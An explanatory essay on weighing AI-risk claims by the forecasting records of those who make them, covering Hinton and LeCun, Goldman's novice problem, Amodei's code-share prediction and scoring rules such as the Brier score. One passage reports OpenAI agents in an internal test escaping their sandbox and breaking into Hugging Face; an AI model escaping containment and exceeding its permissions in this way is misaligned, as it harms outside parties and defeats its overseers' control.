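# Weighing Claims About AI Risk by the Track Records of Those Who Make Them

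## Why track records are proposed as a guide to whom to believe

A track record is all the predictions a person or organisation has made that have come due, including the misses, together with their outcomes. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), people who warn of disaster, people who dismiss the warnings and people who sell the technology have been making predictions for years, and many of those have now come due. Most policymakers and members of the public cannot judge the technical arguments, so there is some sense in the proposal that they should decide how much to believe these people by how their earlier predictions turned out.

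### A dispute that a listener cannot settle

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction. He argues that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, without a sudden leap to an all-powerful machine.

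Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave to the *Guardian*. He reasons, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals, and that some of those could give it a reason to get rid of people even if nobody intends harm.

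Hinton and LeCun disagree even about something that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hinton counts this among the things people dismissed as fantasy a few years ago that have now happened. LeCun thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and blames leaky, badly designed "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them.

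Legislators are already hearing such testimony. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026. On 5 October the New York City Council called all 51 members to a hearing on a package of AI bills, where three former lab researchers testified. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that on the current path humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", as Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case, Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

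More study would not necessarily help a council member here. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that even colleagues with the same training background, employer and data often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be.

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk have already cited track records. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's figure partly because, he said, Hinton's predictions have all been wrong. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He said he gives a number to convey that something very grave has a real chance of happening, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

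That reply is only partly convincing, because people do get into cars that have a tiny chance of rolling over, so the comparison depends on the size of the probability. Hinton also told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that nobody knows how to estimate the probability and that 1 percent would be a foolish answer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). Ruling out 1 percent is itself a claim that could be too high or too low. To support his charge, Huang would need a list of Hinton's predictions and their outcomes, including the predictions that were right.

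### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI risk differ widely in kind, and a person may have a good record on one kind and no record on another.

Some of the claims concern what AI will be able to do. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Coxon told the council that AI was close to being able to do his own job at Anthropic. Claims about ability are the easiest to check, because researchers can see whether any system reaches a given score by a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems.

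Hinton used to think that a catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. Dates like these are hard to interpret unless the speaker defines the event. For example, in the latest large survey of AI researchers available to Sarma and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

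That 69-year gap involves claims about AI's effect on society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do, its deployment, and the transformation of society. Even when a machine can do a job, whether employers hand it over depends on costs, laws and habits that no benchmark measures. Someone could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about employment.

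The last topic is the likelihood of a catastrophe, which speakers give as a probability expressing how strongly they expect it. Strictly, a forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or a range, a date, and a test for whether it came true. Hinton's statement has a range and a loose date. Its test is unusual because one of the two outcomes would leave nobody alive to apply it. The figure also varies between accounts. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an If Anyone Builds It web page from the camp that expects AI to kill everyone, puts Hinton's independent assessment at above 50 percent.

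For ordinary questions, a forecaster would start from a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened before. To estimate whether a company will ship a product on the day it announced, the forecaster would count how many of its earlier announced dates it met. Those earlier announcements are the reference class, the group of past cases that supplies the base rate. Hinton says nobody can estimate the risk from AI because humanity has never dealt with a technology that might soon be cleverer than people, so he sees no reference class for it.

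Public statements often bundle several of these claims together. Coxon wrote when he resigned that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That sentence contains a catastrophe, a date, an implied claim about ability, and a report of what his colleagues think, which is not a prediction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the extinction scenario but defends Coxon as a witness. Marcus argues that Coxon is well placed to describe the thinking inside the two companies after about three years there, but that other things he says are speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon's forecasting record is useful for judging the extinction date but has little bearing on his report about colleagues.

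### The novice and the rival experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*, asking whether a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other can have good reason to trust one more than the other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to judge by, and will not become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, but Goldman thought it need not be. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

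Arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding which expert to believe. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't check whether it is true and "exoteric" if they can, and he presumes that much of any expert's argument is esoteric. A novice can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, though a skilled debater can create the same impression. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends that readers faced with the split among scientists look at the arguments on each side, which is good advice for those who can follow the arguments but doesn't help those who can't.

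Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views separately. A thousand followers who repeat whatever a guru says add nothing to the guru's opinion. More exactly, a second expert's agreement adds something only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. More than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on AI risk, and how much their agreement should persuade a novice depends on how they came to sign. Hinton was already giving a figure of about 10 percent in 2023, so he was not echoing Coxon. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who also backed Coxon's warning, had written an influential 2016 paper with Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic. Some shared influence seems likely in that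 case. LeCun makes a similar objection when he traces much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philosophical movement long preoccupied with AI risk. The same question of independence applies to people who share LeCun's doubts.

Credentials don't settle this dispute, because people on both sides have won the same prize. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, in which established people certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A prize for deep learning is good evidence that its winners understand deep learning, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee what societies will do with it.

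An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But in AI, nearly everyone has something at stake: Huang sells chips, LeCun runs a start-up, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology they warn about.

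The remaining source of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. Novices at first seem unable to use it, because someone with no usable opinions about a field can't judge whether an expert's past answers in it were right.

Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day, anyone in Santa Fe can find out by looking up. If someone keeps making statements that only a specialist could assess at the time, and anyone can later see that they were true, a novice can infer that this person has some way of knowing that others lack, without understanding what it is.

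Repairs work the same way. A car owner who could not have diagnosed the fault can see that the car runs again. Someone could answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck, but Goldman points out that many expert answers are chosen from a huge number of possibilities. Nobody picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands, or the steps for landing a spacecraft on the moon, by guessing. An expert's proven record can also give us reason to trust other people whom that expert has trained or vouched for.

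The eclipse example favors track records, though, because the same mechanics govern every eclipse. A person deciding in 2000 whether to believe the astronomers' prediction for 2130 can rely on how their earlier predictions turned out. Someone deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun must also decide before the outcome is known, but has no such assurance that the next development will resemble the last.

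In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he wondered what the word "expert" could then mean. So he set out to judge experts by their track records, collecting checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of them and waiting to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the subject specialists did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters. They were generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

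His work complicates a council member's choice of whom to believe. Domain experts know how AI systems work, while superforecasters have shown that they can forecast, but mostly on other subjects.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the case for weighing people by their records needs four things to be true.

1. Listeners can mark predictions. Given the statement and the outcome, a fair-minded outsider can settle whether it came true. The eclipse passes easily. The Hugging Face break-in, which Hinton and LeCun read in opposite ways, does not. Sarma and colleagues also report that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its methods. The test comes in the next section, on turning public statements into predictions with a definite right and wrong.

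2. Skill persists. People who did better than others in the past tend to do better again; otherwise a good record is only luck. Testing this takes a method of scoring that allows for luck, and then a comparison of how forecasters, AI researchers, platforms, companies and critics have actually done.

3. Skill carries over to the claim at issue. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) pushes this about as far as it will go. Find the economists who believed in an early ("pre-Clovis") settlement of the Americas back when that was unpopular, the blog suggests, half joking, and invest in whatever company they recommend. If reasoning is a general ability, the advice ought to work. For AI the leap is from benchmarks and release dates to human extinction, and its test comes in two parts: whether near-term accuracy goes with accuracy about the long term, and what any record can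 show about an event that has never happened.

4. Listeners can find the record and use it. Goldman himself concedes that a novice will only occasionally know the records of the experts in a dispute; a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look them up. A city council is better placed, since it can ask each witness for dated predictions and has time to check them. It would still have to decide how far a good or bad record should move it, given the other four kinds of evidence. That is a problem for the later sections on setting a weight and acting on a warning.

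Each premise can be partly true, and a listener can accept some and reject others. Someone who accepts all of them except that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another would give a good track record a lot of weight on next year's benchmark scores but none on extinction.

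## Turning a public statement into a prediction that can be marked

Most public statements about AI lack something a marker needs. People say that a thing will happen "soon", or that it "could" happen, and anyone who later wants to know whether they were right has to supply the missing date, probability or test. That leaves a lot of room for bias, because a marker who already knows the outcome can choose the reading that gives the verdict they expected. Doing things in a fixed order leaves less room:

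1. Find the original wording and its date, in a transcript or recording if there is one.
2. Identify the event, the deadline and how confident the speaker was. If one of them is missing, write down that it is missing.
3. Fix the test before looking at the outcome, including what to do about borderline cases.
4. Collect every prediction the source made in some period, and not just the ones people remember.
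5. Mark them all by the same rules and publish the reasons.

The third step is hard to apply to old predictions, because the marker usually knows what happened. The next best thing is to write out every reasonable reading of the prediction and give the verdict under each.

### Amodei's 90 percent

On 10 March 2025, the host of a public event asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about jobs (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Amodei described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

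Journalists soon changed the wording. Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90 percent "of all the code produced", and a photo caption said AI would be writing all code within a year, omitting Amodei's "may" and making him sound more certain than he was. Ten months later, another article, Fortune (2026), gave the deadline as six to nine months, three months later than he had said.

The real deadline was 10 September 2025. Amodei's confidence is harder to establish. On the evening he made the prediction, he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in perhaps two to four years. About code he said only "I think", which suggests better than even odds. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took the middle of his range, four and a half months, as his median and inferred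 that he gave the prediction about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months.

The remaining question is whether the event happened, which depends on whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general, so he most naturally meant everyone's, and if so he was wrong by a long way. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In January 2026 Fortune put the figure at 20 to 40 percent for most businesses other than Anthropic.

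A more generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. A little over seven months after the statement, Redwood Research estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI was writing about 50 percent of the lines that engineers merged into the shared code base. A minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. With all other useful code included, such as single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

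Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. As Redwood Research points out, someone who reads the whole exchange can get roughly the right idea, but the journalists who covered it mostly reported the first answer.

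Anthropic's later figures show when the rest of the company caught up. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 percent, while the head of its coding tool was saying "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80 percent of merged lines as of May 2026. According to a footnote, the company's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they said 90 percent or more. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing the company's amended stock-market prospectus, that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026. All these numbers come from the company whose forecast is at issue, though a prospectus deserves more trust than a remark on stage because a company can be sued over what its prospectus says.

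If "contributions" in the prospectus means about the same as merged lines, Anthropic probably crossed 90 percent between May and September 2026.

| Whose code, and which code | True by 10 September 2025? | When it reached 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | No | Not by January 2026 |
| Anthropic's, merged lines | No, it was still around 50 percent in October | Probably May to September 2026, 8 to 12 months late |
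| Anthropic's, including throwaway scripts | Possibly | Unclear, perhaps not long after the deadline |
| A minority of Anthropic's teams, merged lines | Possibly | By October 2025 |

On a fair yes-or-no marking, the prediction missed. It might be correct only if we read it more narrowly than he stated it, or count more kinds of code than people usually have in mind.

But recording only that a prediction missed its deadline leaves out how far off it was. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Someone who said in March 2025 that the share would stay below half for the next five years would have won a six-month bet against Amodei, but would have been much further from the truth. So it makes sense to record both whether the event met its deadline and how late it came. Amodei allowed at most six months, and the event came 14 to 18 months after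 he spoke.

Predictions that come true late should get credit only up to some limit, because otherwise a prediction that something will happen could never be marked wrong. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a trend over many years, but it is too wide for a six-month forecast, which could come true a year or two late and still pass.

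The critics' forecasts need the same treatment. In Redwood Research's post, the writer predicted that Amodei would be wrong and guessed that a full forecast would have beaten his by a little over one "bit", which means giving roughly twice the probability to what happened. But the writer never wrote out that full forecast, so a marker can't give credit for it. The post does contain one forecast that can be marked, which put the 90 percent point at 9 to 15 months after Amodei's statement. The true date seems to have fallen near the end of that range or slightly past it.

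Some people object to counting lines of code. In a forum post titled *Dario Amodei*, an evaluator marked the claim false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and that Amodei probably meant something like that. The commenter has the stronger argument, though lines are a poor guide to how much work AI is doing. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. That is a good reason not to be too impressed by the prediction, even if it had come true on time, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction came true.

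### Hedges, conditions and moving definitions

Amodei's twelve-month statement differs because it says "may". If AI had been writing essentially all code by March 2026, his supporters could have called the statement a hit. AI wasn't, and they can say he only mentioned a possibility. "May" and "could" are compatible with a 5 percent chance and with a 60 percent chance, so no outcome counts against a statement that relies on them. The marker should either get a probability from the speaker or leave the statement out of the record, and should decide which before knowing the outcome. The same applies to a sceptic who says that progress "could" stall.

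Warnings are often conditional. At the same event, Amodei discussed AI models that could guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon. He said that "if those risks aren't mitigated", the number of people able to do such highly destructive things would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. He also said that Anthropic would have to build in safeguards before releasing such models. Suppose AI companies do this and the rise never happens. A critic may call the warning a false alarm and a supporter may say it worked, but the outcome alone supports neither claim, because the condition never held. A marker can therefore leave the prediction unscored, while still scoring any part of the statement that doesn't depend on the condition, such as when models would become capable of giving this help.

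Vagueness about the event is worse than vagueness about the date. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Part of its definition was intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". This leaves unclear how many disciplines count as "most", and whether a system qualifies if it produces prize-worthy mathematics but has never planned a successful experiment in biology. Redwood Research tried to make the statement testable well before it came due. That is the right time to do it, because once early 2027 has passed, Anthropic will have a reason to prefer an easy test and its critics will have a reason to prefer a hard one.

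Definitions can also change after a forecast is made, as when "the code" became the code "on many teams". That change helped the forecaster, but others hurt the forecaster. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss. Its test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, as shown by falling demand or headcount. Headcount rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023.

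That makes Hinton's advice about training look bad. But his prediction was about how well the software would perform, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. The prediction might well fail a test of performance too, but that test would have to compare software and radiologists as they were in 2021. The Ledger's history for this entry begins in June 2026, so its compilers wrote their test about five years after the deadline. They also report that two AI models, working blind, agreed with the verdict. If the models applied the same test, their agreement isn't evidence that the test was the right one.

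### Which predictions get counted

On 4 September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 forecasts, 5 of them settled. Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four settled forecasts were wrong. They were Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

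The score of one in five doesn't show that any particular forecaster is unreliable, because the five forecasts come from five different people. By its own description, the site also logs the "loudest" predictions, and a prediction usually gets loud by being surprising. Imagine a forecaster who makes 100 predictions and gets 70 right, including only 2 of the 10 most startling. A scorecard of those ten would accurately show 20 percent, but a reader who took that for the forecaster's general reliability would be badly misled.

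The selection is also one-sided, because all five settled forecasts said that AI would do something by a certain date. They can't be used to identify people who expected too little of AI. Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away is on the list but hasn't been settled. To compare enthusiasts with sceptics, a marker would need to collect statements from both over the same years, including the dull ones.

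The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this problem by ending each issue with predictions for the next twelve months and grading every one of them in the following issue. It has made 78 predictions since 2018, nine of which are still open. It graded the 69 made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

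The weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that they mark their own work, and they tell readers to treat the partials with suspicion. The score would be 48 percent if all 13 partials were misses and 67 percent if all were hits, a difference of 19 percentage points. Partials have also become more common. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, the authors graded 2 as hits, 5 as partials and 3 as misses. With half credit for partials, that year's score is 45 percent, down from 60 the year before. Counting only full hits, the drop is much steeper, from 50 percent to 20.

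None of this shows that the authors marked their own predictions too leniently, and in places they were strict. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this a miss in 2019 and left it as one, even though chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They think most of their misses were like this one, right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

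People who grade themselves also choose what to predict, and could choose easy things. The authors reply that most of their predictions are of unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so 50 percent is the wrong benchmark. That may be true, but they give no probabilities, so an outsider can't tell whether a hit rate of 48 percent is impressive. Nor does scoring 48 percent against the Ledger's 20 show that they are better forecasters than the people on it, because the Ledger's compilers chose other people's boldest claims, some of them years old, while the authors wrote their own questions with a one-year deadline in mind.

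Deleting predictions distorts a record more than generous marking does. If someone makes 20 predictions, gets 10 right and later deletes 6 of the misses, the remaining record shows 10 right out of 14, or 71 percent instead of 50, even though every verdict on it is correct. Keeping copies guards against this. The Ledger links to archived versions of its sources and shows how each entry has changed, and the State of AI Report promises never to edit a prediction after publication.

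Marking predictions gives people a reason to stop saying anything definite. Redwood Research's writer worried about this when criticising Amodei, and promised to make a point of praising company heads who make checkable short-term predictions. Somebody with 23 published predictions that turned out wrong has told the public more than somebody who has never said anything that could be wrong. An empty record should therefore count as no evidence, rather than as a clean record.

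### An error in a formal survey

People who run forecasting surveys can still make mistakes with wording, although writing the event, the date and the test themselves should protect them from most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts for forecasts. According to an early report, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress.

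*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reproduces the question. The institute asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It did not ask how likely each scenario was, which is a different question. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote isn't saying that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

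titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how far apart the answers could be. In fact there were three questions in play, because a footnote in the report described yet another one, the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. Take an expert who really does think there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Suppose this expert also thinks that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly see it 20 percent of the time when progress was slower. Then the chance that the panel picks "rapid" is

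0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

The question the institute did ask requires the same expert to predict a share of votes. If about 85 percent of members would vote "rapid" in a rapid world and about 20 percent in a slower one, the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average, about 35 percent, because the institute's scoring rule penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20 percent, the share in the more likely case. An expert with one fixed belief could therefore correctly answer 20, 23, 35 or 36, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

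Probably few of the experts went through this. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel has said he misread it. titotal thinks nobody can be sure what the 23 percent means, since people probably interpreted the question differently.

The institute changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design because they want to measure the panel's accuracy, and in 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that this was a fair point about the report, which covered 18 questions, but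 thought this question mattered more than most because only a handful dealt with AI progress in general.

The defence of the design is reasonable, but the institute still replaced the question people care about with one it could score. titotal suggested asking both. The experts would first say how likely they think rapid progress is, though nobody may ever be able to mark that answer, and then separately predict how the panel will vote.

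## Scoring a record and allowing for luck

Once a marker has settled which of someone's predictions came true, a useful score has to reflect how sure the person was. A count of correct predictions gives the same credit to someone who said 55 percent as to someone who said 99 percent. Anyone reading the score also has to allow for easy questions and for luck.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

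The usual measure is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1.

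Someone who gives 75 percent to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the same forecast 0.125 because it uses the original version of the rule, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions the two versions rank people identically, but a score of 0.30 under the original version is 0.15 under the other.

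The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for giving the actual outcome 50 percent, 2 bits for 25 percent, about 6.6 bits for 1 percent, and infinitely many for 0 percent.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.01 percent, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. The logarithmic score is therefore better for distinguishing between people who assign small probabilities to disasters, but it also means one rash answer can ruin a long record. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) found that nearly all studies of forecasting skill used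 some version of the Brier score.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so, she expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain it will happen, she expects 0.30, and if she says 50 percent, she expects 0.25. In general, saying *q* when you believe *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score. A rule that averaged the unsquared gaps between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because she would expect 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

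Tournament organisers can lose the property by accident. Many of them average a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open, and close the question as soon as the event happens. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) point out that this rewards people for overstating the chance of anything that could happen early. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two are forum names.)

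Suppose a 100-day question is about an event that will happen either on day 10 or not at all, with even odds. If it happens, the first ten days make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up a tenth of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50 percent would therefore get the best average score by reporting 91 percent for those ten days. Questions about AI progress very often take the form "will this happen by that date?", so a careless organiser could end up rewarding people for exaggerating.

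### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance happen. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same 100 questions about whether certain AI events will happen, and 40 of the events do. Ana gives each event a 40 percent chance. Ben gives 50 of them a 90 percent chance and the other 50 a 10 percent chance.

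| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Events given 90 percent | none | 50, of which 35 happened (70 percent) |
| Events given 40 percent | 100, of which 40 happened (40 percent) | none |
| Events given 10 percent | none | 50, of which 5 happened (10 percent) |
| Starting point: score for always stating the base rate | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Added for poor calibration | 0 | 0.02 |
| Subtracted for discrimination | 0 | 0.09 |
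| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.97 bits | 0.79 bits |

The starting point is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The calibration penalty is the squared gap between the probability Ben gave and how often the events happened, averaged over his questions. The gap is 0.2 for half the questions and zero for the rest, so the penalty is 0.02. His credit for discrimination is the squared distance between the frequency in each pile and the overall 40 percent, averaged the same way. That distance is 0.3 for both piles, so the credit is 0.09.

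Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are nearly useless because she can't say which events are more likely than others. Ben is overconfident about his first pile, but a listener who knows his record can correct for that by reading his 90 percent as 70, and the corrected forecasts would score 0.15. No correction would improve Ana's forecasts, because they contain only the base rate. For someone deciding whom to listen to, poor discrimination is therefore a worse fault than overconfidence.

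The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini thinks Ben's fault is common in talk about AI. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that many people he speaks to have very confident opinions about where AI is going. He thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. So he put about 30 questions online. For half of them, participants give the probability of an event, and for the other half they give a range that they are 90 percent sure will contain the answer. He offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their answers had held up.

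Ranges like these make overconfidence easy to spot. On 15 of them, a calibrated person should miss one or two. If the questions are independent, such a person would miss five or more only about 1 percent of the time. The width of the ranges needs checking too, because someone who says that a test score will be between 0 and 100 percent will never miss but, like Ana, gives no information.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts about AI have been too narrow. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions with numerical answers on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. About 8 of the 16 answers should have fallen inside the middle half of their forecasts. Two did, both on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on some topic.

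But people are not always overconfident. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts gave 90 percent ranges, only one of which had turned out wrong when the article appeared. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) took some 2,000 forecasts by professional analysts from intelligence reports and translated words like "likely" into numbers. The forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50 percent. A listener should move forecasts like those further from 50 percent and Ben's closer to it.

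### What to compare a score with

Ben's 0.17 looks worse than the 0.09 of a third forecaster, Cy, who answers a different set of 100 questions. Each asks whether some startling announcement will come true on time. Ten of the announcements do, and Cy gives all 100 a 10 percent chance. He has shown no more discrimination than Ana. He scores well because 90 of the 100 answers are no, and anyone who knew the base rate could have matched him.

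Comparing scores on different questions can therefore easily mislead, even when experts do it. Harford notes that on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy, the best AI forecasters now score 68.8 out of 100 and the typical superforecaster scores 68.9. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The organisers adjust for difficulty, but they admit that their method gets less reliable over time.

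One remedy is to measure how much better a forecaster did than a simple rule. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the rule's, so 0 means no better than the rule and 1 means perfect. Against the base rate, Ana and Cy both get 0 and Ben gets 0.29. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a small tournament on COVID-19 for public health practitioners in England. In the first round, the 17 participants' skill scores ranged from −0.33 to 0.68, with a median of 0.27, but the baseline was a rational person with no information, which is a low bar.

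The choice of rule can determine who looks good. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40 to 50 to 60 percent in successive years, then reaches 71 the next year. "No change" would have predicted 60, and extending the trend would have predicted 70. An enthusiast who said 69 easily beats "no change" but not the trend, so the forecast shows no insight beyond extrapolation. On questions about whether a dramatic event will happen by a fixed date, "no change" is much harder to beat, and a sceptic can score well by repeating it. Forecasters should therefore have to beat the rule that matches their own leaning, which is the trend for enthusiasts and "no change" for sceptics.

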